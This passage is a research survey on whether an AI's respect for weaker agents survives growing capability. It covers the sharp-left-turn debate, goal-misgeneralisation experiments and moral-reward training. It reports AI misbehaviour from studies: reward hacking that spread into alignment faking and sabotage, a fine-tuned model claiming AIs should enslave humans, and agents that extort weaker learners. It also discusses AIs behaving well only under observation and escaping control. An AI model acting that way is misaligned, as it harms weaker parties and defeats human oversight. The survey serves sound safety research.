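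His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire because apes couldn't reason about genes. Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness, but they did not start pursuing it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

The analogy with evolution also gives some reason to think that respect could last. People's desires no longer reliably lead to the result that evolution favoured, but the desires themselves have lasted through an enormous growth in capability. People still enjoy good meals, and most still love their children. An AI that values other agents for themselves might likewise go on valuing them.

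Respect is most at risk if it was only a side effect of other motives, as genetic fitness was for apes. This includes compliance under observation and a learned human norm that the AI follows out of habit without caring about it. Reciprocity would survive, but it would no longer protect anyone too weak to retaliate.

Soares acknowledges that his prediction is hard to test. He doesn't count an AI's correct answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects AIs to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AIs that passed certain levels of capability without such a turn, although he couldn't say in advance which levels. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. The difficulty of testing his prediction is a weakness in the argument, since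 a long run of well-behaved models would fit his view about as well as his opponents'.

The argument also combines several predictions that could fail separately. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divide it into these claims:

| Claim | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities generalise far | An AI performs well in many fields without specific training for them |
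| 1a (optional) | Its abilities in different fields generalise at the same time |
| 1b (optional) | They generalise in a sudden jump |
| 2. Alignment techniques fail | Methods that worked on earlier versions stop working during the change |
| 3. Humans cannot intervene | People miss the change, or notice it but cannot fix the problem in time |

Only the second claim concerns values. Showing that AI progress is gradual therefore answers claim 1b, and perhaps weakens claim 3, but does not show that values will hold.

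Krakovna and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI's capabilities might leap ahead. It might gain a lasting memory and build up knowledge until it reaches a critical point, or it might come to understand that it is an AI in training and plan accordingly. They left the mechanisms behind the second claim for a later post. One of them later added that a more general argument for concern needs only a weaker version of that claim, that some methods fail to carry over to more powerful systems.

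### Errors that correct themselves

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 restatement written at the AI company Goodfire, drops the sudden jump. It covers what happens when training leaves small flaws in a model. For example, a model might pick up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. When it uses the rule, its code crashes or its simulated bridge behaves oddly. The model then looks for the mistake and learns to distrust the rule without help from its trainers.

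Suppose training was meant to make the model nice but also rewarded flattery, so that the model likes making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but nothing shows it that the desire is wrong in the way a crash shows that a program has a bug. Whether it tries to get rid of the desire therefore depends on what else it wants. It might decide that it dislikes flattery, or that it dislikes being nice.

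One reply is that an AI could want to have the values its trainers intended and would then correct itself towards them. The essay answers that trainers would first have to instil that wish cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions.

The same reasoning offers some hope. If an AI reviews its desires in the light of its strongest values, one that valued regard for others most would have a reason to remove its own urge to exploit people. Much therefore depends on which values training instils before the AI starts examining itself, and *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives reason to doubt that training would instil such regard. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the right thing to do. An AI that cared only about the problems would score slightly better, so training would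 favour it.

This argument gives direct reason to doubt that an AI's regard for others would last, whereas Soares's argument mostly gives reason to doubt that its habits would. This argument would look weaker if developers measured a model's concern for others before and after long training on mathematics and programming and found that it had not diminished.

### Is evolution evidence about AI?

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with human evolution should play no part in the argument. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he explains humanity's sudden rise by a peculiarity of evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

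Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by preserving learning that was previously lost, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result.

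Pope also denies that modern people's use of condoms shows how trained values fail in a new environment. He argues that each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so modern and ancient people differ as two AIs would if developers trained them on different data. The comparison therefore doesn't tell us how one trained AI would behave after its situation changed.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is not reassured, because if values depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing their data and methods can expect the values to keep changing too. He also thinks evolution must count as some evidence, because everyone would have taken it as good news about AI if humans had developed gradually and consciously pursued genetic fitness.

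A small calculation shows how much they differ. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes sharp left turns. Suppose that someone gives G a 20 per cent chance before looking at human history, and that humans were certain to have a sharp left turn if G is true. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of one when G is false, the fact that they had one raises the probability of G to 71 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance of one when G is false, it raises the probability only to 22 per cent. Pope puts that last chance close to 100 per cent, in which case human history hardly changes the probability of G. Mowshowitz is right that a different history would have been good news, but this doesn't make the history we have much worse news than we should have expected.

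Pope bases his positive case on current practice. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects no serious conflict between any technique and any advance, which makes 88 pairs. To test this, he proposes that researchers pick pairs at random and check whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Several such cases would be evidence against his view.

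Success would be weaker evidence than he hopes, because the advances on his list are fairly small. Mowshowitz grants that it is good news when techniques work across models of similar ability, but pessimists expect the techniques to fail once models are much more capable.

Pope himself thinks the riskiest route to rapid progress is one in which AIs may increasingly choose or write the data that trains their successors. Over repeated rounds, their values could drift away from ones humans can live with. Learned human norms would weaken first, since they come from human writing. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to behave a certain way in one kind of situation mainly makes it behave similarly in similar situations.

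The difficulty for respect is deciding which situations are similar. A promise to a helpless partner and a promise to an equal are both promises, but they have little in common for an agent that keeps promises because it fears losing business.

### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He reasons that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should extend further than the ability to act. His first piece of evidence is that reward models, which score another model's behaviour according to what people want, are much easier to train than the large models they are built on. Developers often build a reward model by adding a single simple layer to a large model already trained on language.

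Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do, gives an example of the same idea. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

If Millidge's argument is right, a very capable AI would probably not hurt weaker agents through ignorance of what hurts them. But an AI that can perfectly predict which actions people would condemn can use that knowledge to avoid getting caught. It is at least as useful to an AI that behaves well only when observed as to one that has regard for others. The argument would also be weaker if reward models scored ordinary behaviour correctly but scored plans from much more capable systems incorrectly.

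### Whether the motive is general

In early 2025 Byrnes tried to show how both sides could be right. He observes that humans can keep learning without a teacher because they produce new ideas, recognise which ones make sense, and build on those. He judged that public models at the time could not yet do all of this to any great extent, but expected later systems to. A system with this ability will keep inventing new options for itself, and will therefore keep entering situations unlike those it learned in.

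He illustrates this with Ev, a fictional demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them drives that serve them well in the Africa of that time, then leaves them alone. One is a love of high viewpoints, from which people can spot food and danger. When she returns, she finds people sitting indoors, enjoying the views in a video game. The drive hasn't changed, but people have built a world in which it leads to something Ev never intended.

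Regard for others could go wrong in the same way. An AI that enjoys making others happy might create simple beings that are happier, more grateful and easier to please than humans. It would have kept its motive as it became more capable, but it would no longer direct that motive at humans.

According to Byrnes, optimists assume that an AI has a robust motive to be helpful and point out that this motive can guide it in many new situations. Pessimists doubt that the motive is robust. They think the AI may want to help only in the way it learned to, among options it already knew, and may stop wanting to help if its understanding of the world changes completely. The market agent's record is consistent with either kind of motive.

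Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism and finds them all weak. Humans might stay involved in every step of an AI's learning, as they mostly did when he wrote, but he expects people to build AIs that can learn without them. An AI might apply its intelligence only to its assigned task, but it could also apply that intelligence to its own motives. Developers may do better than Ev because they can inspect and supervise their AI, but nobody has seen a chosen motive last through open-ended learning.

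Another possibility is to give AIs human-like social and moral drives and accept whatever they come to value, much as each generation leaves the future to its children. These AIs would start out with regard for others, but there would be no guarantee of how they would eventually treat people.

The pessimists are wrong only if a system can learn by itself for a long time, discover options its trainers had never considered, and still treat weaker partners as it did before. Early evidence from a much smaller change than this is mixed at best. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with a version trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two differed on tests close to the training material but hardly at all in more realistic conversations and tasks.

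### An AI that cares only slightly

An AI might not need to care much about weaker agents to keep from cheating them. In the previous section's model, it won't cheat a helpless partner if the weight it gives the partner's interests is at least its own gain from cheating divided by the partner's loss. If a powerful AI would gain only a millionth of what humans would lose, a weight of one in a million would be enough.

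The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued to Soares in a 2023 online exchange that humans care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker agents. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found this confidence strange because humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

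Christiano saw no good reason why humans should be a special case. AIs learn to imitate people, and their training often rewards them for seeming kind. A preference so slight would barely hurt an AI's performance, so training would do little to remove it. He accepted the objection that evolution largely stopped shaping humans before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they grow more capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

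Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give humans an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived, or satisfy a baby's preferences without ever letting the baby grow up. He suspected that humans themselves, if they met a young alien species, would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted.

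Christiano replied that decent helpers consult those they are helping and try something else if the help is unwelcome. Respecting a creature's preferences usually includes respecting its wish to run its own life, and this doesn't require the helper to solve deep philosophical problems. Soares was picturing a subtler failure, in which the creatures agree to each small change and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

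Christiano and Soares differed more about what form an AI's caring would take than about how much it would care. Christiano considers ordinary, sensible care fairly natural for a mind to develop. In his view, someone who has seen such care develop once, in humans, might start with even odds that it will develop again, and arguments about humanity's peculiar history might reduce that to 10 per cent but not to 0.1 per cent. Soares thinks there are very many ways of caring about the weak, most of which would leave people dead or unrecognisable. The exchange led him to give a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive but alter them to suit itself.

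Soares and Christiano disagree about tiny amounts of regard for others, and experiments could provide evidence on the question. If capable models helping a weaker party reliably stopped when it objected, even when nobody rewarded them for stopping, Soares's position would look weaker. Christiano's position would look weaker if such concern vanished under further training as soon as it reduced the model's reward.

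Slight kindness also protects the weak only while sparing them requires little sacrifice. A comment on Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if the AI is fairly weak. A very powerful AI would gain a negligible advantage from doing so. If that is right, a moderately superior AI could be more dangerous to humans than an overwhelmingly superior one with the same values. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, mainly through conflict and rapid industrialisation.

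Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their main position. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book, warns against treating niceness as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, and may behave well for quite different reasons. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a forum post reviewing the dispute, describes it as unresolved. A commenter on the post argued that even an AI with truly human values might not be reassuring, since both the Buddha and Stalin had human values.

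### Human values under sudden power

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, raised a similar worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems often go wrong when their inputs differ greatly from their training data, and he saw no reason to think human values are any more reliable. Even an AI that did exactly what people asked might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. They might then get more or less random answers when they applied their values.

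If he is right, even an accurate copy of human character in an AI doesn't solve the problem. Human regard for others and learned norms both developed among people who could rarely do whatever they liked to everyone else. The same doubt applies to any group of humans who control a very capable AI. Soares made a related remark to Christiano that granting people's wishes can easily ruin them if they receive power before wisdom.

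Dai's claim would look weaker if people who suddenly gained great power over others usually treated them as well as before. There are many cases in history of people gaining such power, but none in which they also became far more intelligent than everyone else.

### The first real opportunity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus mainly on a problem that would remain even if values usually generalised well. Developers can study and correct an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, but their methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could defeat them. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test repeatedly on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

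Carlsmith's problem of generalisation without room for mistakes, described in the first section, is much the same. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though, he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, and thinks AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such AIs to turn down chances to take power, and wants developers who must rely on them in this way to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

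Another answer is that progress may be gradual. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that if each model is only 10 per cent more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Small steps give developers more chances to notice that something is going wrong. But what an agent can gain from cheating may change abruptly even if its ability grows smoothly. A small drop in a weaker partner's power to retaliate, from just above the previous section's threshold to just below it, is enough to make cheating advantageous.

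The first real opportunity to disregard others without consequence threatens respect that depends on reciprocity or observation, but not respect that comes from a strong enough regard for others. The argument from this opportunity is therefore strongest when developers don't know which disposition they have produced, which is the case at present.

Developers could also try to make the decisive situation more familiar. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training AIs on decisions such as whether to escape human control, and how to run the world if the chance arises. An AI would then have practised refusing power before it had any. The paper warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. If an AI worked out that every opportunity so far had been staged, it might learn to behave well only in staged ones.

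The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares would be weaker if a series of increasingly capable models, each with somewhat more real power than the last, behaved as earlier tests had predicted. A way to tell whether a model believed that an opportunity was real would be even more useful. Qureshi, summarising a 2026 interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes work in which researchers find traits such as flattery or malice in a model's internal activity and turn them up or down. This gives researchers some control over the behaviour, but it does not reveal everything the model understands by an idea as complicated as evil.

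## Experiments on whether trained goals carry over to new situations

In a simple video game, researchers know exactly which goal they rewarded, and they can change the game after training to see what the agent does. Since 2022, they have used such games to show that an agent can perform perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal.

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts skilfully when the game changes but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that has lost its competence does nothing sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can steer towards very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

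Goal misgeneralisation also differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a goal can misgeneralise even if the developers specified it perfectly. The market agent's goal would be misspecified if the developer rewarded profit and the agent found that cheating helpless traders was profitable. Misgeneralisation could occur if the developer rewarded honesty but never included a helpless trader in training. Every reward would be correct, but the agent might learn to be honest only with traders who can punish it.

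### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

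During training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent had learned both moving right and reaching the wall as substitutes for the coin.

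Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and fixed the problem by scattering coins over only the last fifth of the level during training. Agents trained this way went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

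Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still headed for the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until that area was quite large.

In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding another key always let the agent open another chest. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It treated keys as an end rather than a means, and an agent could do the same with bargaining power. Bargaining power is useful among equals, but the agent might keep accumulating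 it long after it had any need to bargain.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues studied a case closer to interaction between agents. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collected repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake throughout.

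When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence did much less damage.

The agent was trained only with reliable partners, so following any partner worked as well as choosing carefully. An observer of the training runs could therefore have thought the agent was good at judging whom to learn from. Its developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively.

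In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent's situation changed because the agent itself became more capable. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and later learning could not undo the mistake.

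This agent stayed in the same environment, but a rule that did no harm while it was weak became ruinous as its skill grew. Pressing every advantage in a negotiation may likewise be harmless until the negotiator becomes skilled. Of these early experiments, this one is closest to the case of an AI that becomes more capable, though it involved trees rather than other agents, and the agent did eventually correct itself wherever the trees could recover.

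Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often. The game-playing agents were also tiny by today's standards and had learned only about their games. Later researchers have tried to find out how much variety in training prevents the failure, and whether language models, which have already learned a great deal about people, fail in similar ways.

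### When every partner can hit back

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. Similarly, in the market of the opening example, all agents can punish a cheat and nothing else can, so "don't cheat agents" and "don't cheat anything that can punish you" earn the same reward.

When two goals fit the training reward equally well, which one an agent learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape, although the training reward had never distinguished the two. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

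An AI trained to respect other agents could plausibly learn to respect only those that can retaliate. Retaliation directly lowers a cheating agent's rewards, whereas harm to its partner affects those rewards only through what the partner does next. For a language model, however, a rule against cheating any agent may be easier to learn than a rule against cheating only those that can retaliate, because human writing has already exposed the model to the concepts of persons and promises.

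To separate the rules, a developer has to break up the pairing. The table gives an illustration.

| What the agent meets in training | Can the agent wrong it? | Can it hit back? | Conduct to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader of equal ability | Yes | Yes | Honest dealing |
| A trader who forgets every deal | Yes | No | Honest dealing |
| A river that floods if the agent takes too much water | No | Yes | Taking only what is safe |
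| A pile of goods that nobody owns | No | No | Taking freely |

The forgetful trader matters most. The river and the unclaimed goods help the agent learn to respect the trader because the trader is someone, not because taking from them is dangerous. The developer also has to reward the agent for being honest with the forgetful trader. If the agent simply keeps whatever it can take, dealing with the forgetful trader will teach it to cheat.

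Even this design leaves other things constant. For instance, all the weak traders might be forgetful, with none that are slow or unable to speak the agent's language. Shah and colleagues call such constants "fixed" features of training and note that there are always many. They imagine an AI that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants and even misleads her about the risk of infection, because it learned to arrange restaurant meals rather than the meetings she prefers.

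Observation is especially hard to remove from training, because a person or program has to see how the agent treats the forgetful trader in order to reward it. Training with weak partners can therefore separate regard for others from reciprocity, but it doesn't separate either from complying because it is being watched. Secretly scoring the agent while it believes it is alone has the same weakness as staging false opportunities, since the agent may learn only that apparent privacy is usually a trick.

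### How many weak partners training needs

Suppose honest dealing scores 1, cheating a helpless trader scores 0, and a share α of the traders in training are helpless. An agent that cheats the helpless and deals honestly with everyone else scores 1 − α on average. If one trader in a thousand is helpless, it scores 0.999. Training that stops once the agent is within a thousandth of the best score could therefore stop with an agent that still cheats the helpless.

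Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result. An agent can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal if the share of situations that could expose that goal is no greater than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, and the team ran experiments to see whether it occurs.

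Researchers trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of mazes that reveal whether it learned the intended goal or the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The standard method, which draws mazes from a fixed mix, produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply generally, and there is no obvious way to convert these numbers into the share of weak partners a language model would need in training.

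Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an approach in which an adversary chooses the situations where the agent has the most *regret*, which is the gap between its result and the best possible one. The agent in the example has a regret of 0 with equals and 1 with helpless traders, so the adversary would keep sending it helpless traders until it stopped cheating them. If training reduces the agent's worst regret to ε or less, its average regret is at most ε under any mix of situations the adversary could have chosen.

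In practice, the adversary usually kept the mouse pursuing the right goal at smaller shares than the standard method needed. The most advanced version succeeded at every share above zero that the researchers tried, but it computed regret exactly by solving each maze, which is seldom possible outside toy problems. One version that estimated regret from the agent's past results did worse than standard training in the maze with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well there by luck, so its past results didn't show how much better it could have done.

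The same difficulty would be worse in a market. Measuring how far an agent fell short in dealing with a weak trader requires knowing how well that trader could have fared, which is much harder to establish than whether a mouse reached some cheese. If the training mix contained no revealing mazes, the adversary could help only when the researchers allowed it to create them by editing other mazes. Likewise, in a market where every trader is strong, it would need permission to make traders weaker.

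As another safeguard, an agent could stop and ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave a CoinRun agent access to an expert that knew how to find moved coins. Asking for help improved the agent's results, but an agent that asked when it was unsure what to do mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and did worse than one that asked at random moments.

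To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When this program could see the full picture of the game, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it could see only the agent's internal representation of the game, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time with the coin absent. The agent's internal representation seems not to have included the coin.

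By analogy, an agent that only ever needed to know whether a partner could punish it might have no separate idea of the partner's interests. It would then have no doubt about how to treat a helpless partner, so it would not stop to ask. A language model is less likely to lack this idea, because it can describe in detail what a helpless person stands to lose, whether or not it cares.

### Moral rewards in simple games

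In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for moral rewards. Its partner mainly played tit-for-tat, a strategy that retaliates against every defection. One version received a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another received a rule-based reward, which penalised it for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

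Some of the moral behaviour carried over to four other two-player games, and the utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner did. But the models behaved differently when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions, which suggests that they had partly learned to respond to the labels rather than the consequences.

The utilitarian reward favors cooperation regardless of the partner's strength, at least at the usual payoffs, so a partner who can never retaliate is as safe as one who always does. Cooperating gives a higher total than defecting whether the partner cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2).

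The calculation changes if the stronger agent can take more. If it could gain 12 by cheating where an equal gains 5, the total would be 12 for cheating and 6 for cooperating, so the utilitarian rule would favor cheating. The rule against defecting on a cooperative partner would still forbid it. Two moral rewards that produce almost the same conduct among equals can therefore favor opposite actions when one party is much stronger, and tests among equals would not show which one a model had learned.

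*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4o, a much larger model. One version learned from examples of purely selfish choices, and another from the choices of *homo moralis*, an economist's model of a person who gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and a partner who cooperates, such a person values defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ and cooperating at 3. They therefore cooperate if κ is at least one half, whether or not the partner can retaliate.

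Both versions learned from a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, and their behavior also differed in two new games, with some inconsistencies. One was the trust game, in which a player hands over money that then grows and relies on the other player to return a fair share. If they play only once, the first player can't punish a partner who keeps it all, so the partner has structural power but no greater ability.

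The choice of training game seems to matter. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a language model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The effect appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The game's difficulty also had to suit the model's capability.

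That contrast matters for an agent that learns from its equals, because keeping agreements and avoiding retaliation are hardest to tell apart in two-player reciprocity. In a public goods game, a player who retaliates by no longer contributing hurts every other player, including those who contributed, so a selfish player has less to fear from any one partner. This may be why agents learned something more general from those games. Another explanation is that the games are more complicated. A training run that varied only the players' power to punish could distinguish between the two explanations.

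Language models without special moral training have shown a rather weak tendency to respect others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where the most profitable action was also wrong, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The models often stopped acting morally when it reduced their payoff. They differed sharply, and the more capable ones did not generally behave better. The study tested only models from 2025, and their partners always had the same moves available as they did.

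### When narrow training spreads

The game experiments suggest that training may teach too narrow a lesson. Work on language models has also found the reverse, where a narrow lesson affects behavior much more broadly than anyone intended.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and other models to write computer code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or claimed that AIs should enslave humans, though they often answered normally. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misbehaviour did not spread to other conversations.

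The flawed code was the same in both cases, but writing it betrayed somebody in only one of them, and the models apparently generalised from that difference. This is cause for concern, but it also gives some hope for respect. If a model can infer a malicious character from a few thousand small betrayals, it may also be able to infer a decent one from many small kindnesses, and a model with a decent character would respect helpless partners whom its training never mentioned.

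*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes a case from training closer to ordinary practice. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic used. It learned to cheat on them, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to accept its training and attempt sabotage.

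Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. An AI that learned to respect others among equals might fail in a similar way, with its behavior depending on how strong the other agents are rather than on the type of task.

Preventing the cheating limited the spread, and so did making the safety training more varied. Telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other misconduct, presumably because cheating no longer implied anything about the model's character.

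*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions against this kind of misbehaviour can hide it, so that it returns when certain features of a situation trigger it. A partner's helplessness might be one such trigger. If so, a developer who then tested the model only with capable, alert users would miss the misbehaviour.

### Training on principles

Developers can also state the principles they want a model to hold and train it on them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to use power with restraint, refuse power they should not have and cooperate with those who oversee them. It also asks them to weigh the welfare of nonhuman beings whose interests matter morally. None of this depends on what the other party can do in return, so the constitution is at least meant to encourage regard for others rather than reciprocity.

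A stated principle shows what the developer intends, but OpenAI's experiment with documents about aligned AI suggested that it may have little effect on how an AI behaves in realistic tasks.

*MoralReason* (2025) describes a demanding test of training on a moral framework. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in line with the framework, then score its choices in scenarios it was not trained on. The test prompt only tells the model to be a helpful assistant, so its score can't come from a reminder of the principles. But the new scenarios differ mainly in their stories. Even if the model did well on every unseen dilemma about hospitals and lifeboats, that would be little evidence of how it would treat a party it could deceive at will.

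Current models may also lack dispositions stable enough to carry over. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models gave different verdicts on the same moral dilemma from one attempt to the next, or changed their verdict after superficial changes in wording. A single good answer is weak evidence about such a model. If it spares a helpless partner 95% of the time and each decision is independent, its chance of sparing the partner a hundred times in a row is only about 0.6%. An occasional lapse is more serious with a helpless partner, who may not survive the first one, than between equals, where it leads to a complaint or a lost customer and the agent can make amends.

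Most of these experiments change an agent's situation but not how capable it is relative to the other parties. Tennant and colleagues moved their models to new games in which both players still had the same moves, and the Anthropic researchers moved theirs from chat to agentic work. Even the trust game changes only who moves last. The agent that cut down its forest did become more capable during the experiment, but there were no other agents for it to respect. To learn what a trained agent does with an advantage in ability, researchers have to place it with others that learn or understand less than it does.

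## Experiments in which learning agents meet weaker learners

Several research groups have paired learning agents that play the same game but differ in foresight. A *naive learner* adjusts its play to raise its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. A *learning-aware agent* takes into account that its partner is also learning and that its own actions change what the partner learns. Press and Dyson proved that a cleverer partner can extort a player like the naive learner, but they did not prove that agents learning by trial and error would discover how to do it.

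### Learning to extort

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) paired learning-aware agents with naive learners in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and its partner got −1. Two naive learners playing each other reliably end up defecting.

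In the main experiment, a naive learner played a batch of ten-round games, adjusted its strategy, and carried only that strategy into the next batch. The learning-aware agent could remember up to 20 consecutive games, and it learned to maximise its total reward across all of them. It could therefore discover that cooperating in an early game made its partner more cooperative in later ones. Both agents had the same kind of neural network, so the gap between them came from how much they remembered and how many future games counted towards the reward they maximised.

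The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive learners. The games began with little defection, and the learning-aware agents took advantage of this towards the end. Someone who watched only the first few games could easily have mistaken these agents for good partners.

Meulemans and colleagues also studied a simpler version in which a strategy is five probabilities of cooperating and a computer can calculate the rewards exactly. The learning-aware agents learned to extort even when they started out always defecting, and their strategies closely matched Press and Dyson's formula. With these payoffs, the formula implies that a three-to-one extorter facing a partner who always cooperates would cooperate in five rounds out of seven, earning about 1.29 a round while its partner earned about 0.43.

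The same thing happened in a more complex game. Two agents shared a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple was worth a point, but apples grew more slowly as the river got dirtier and stopped growing once three squares were polluted. Either agent could clean the river, which earned nothing directly, or zap the other, which froze it for five steps. Learning-aware agents taught their naive partners to zap less and to do most of the cleaning.

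The naive learners still earned more alongside these agents than alongside agents trained by older methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples. As in the theory of extortion, they gained even though the stronger agents exploited them.

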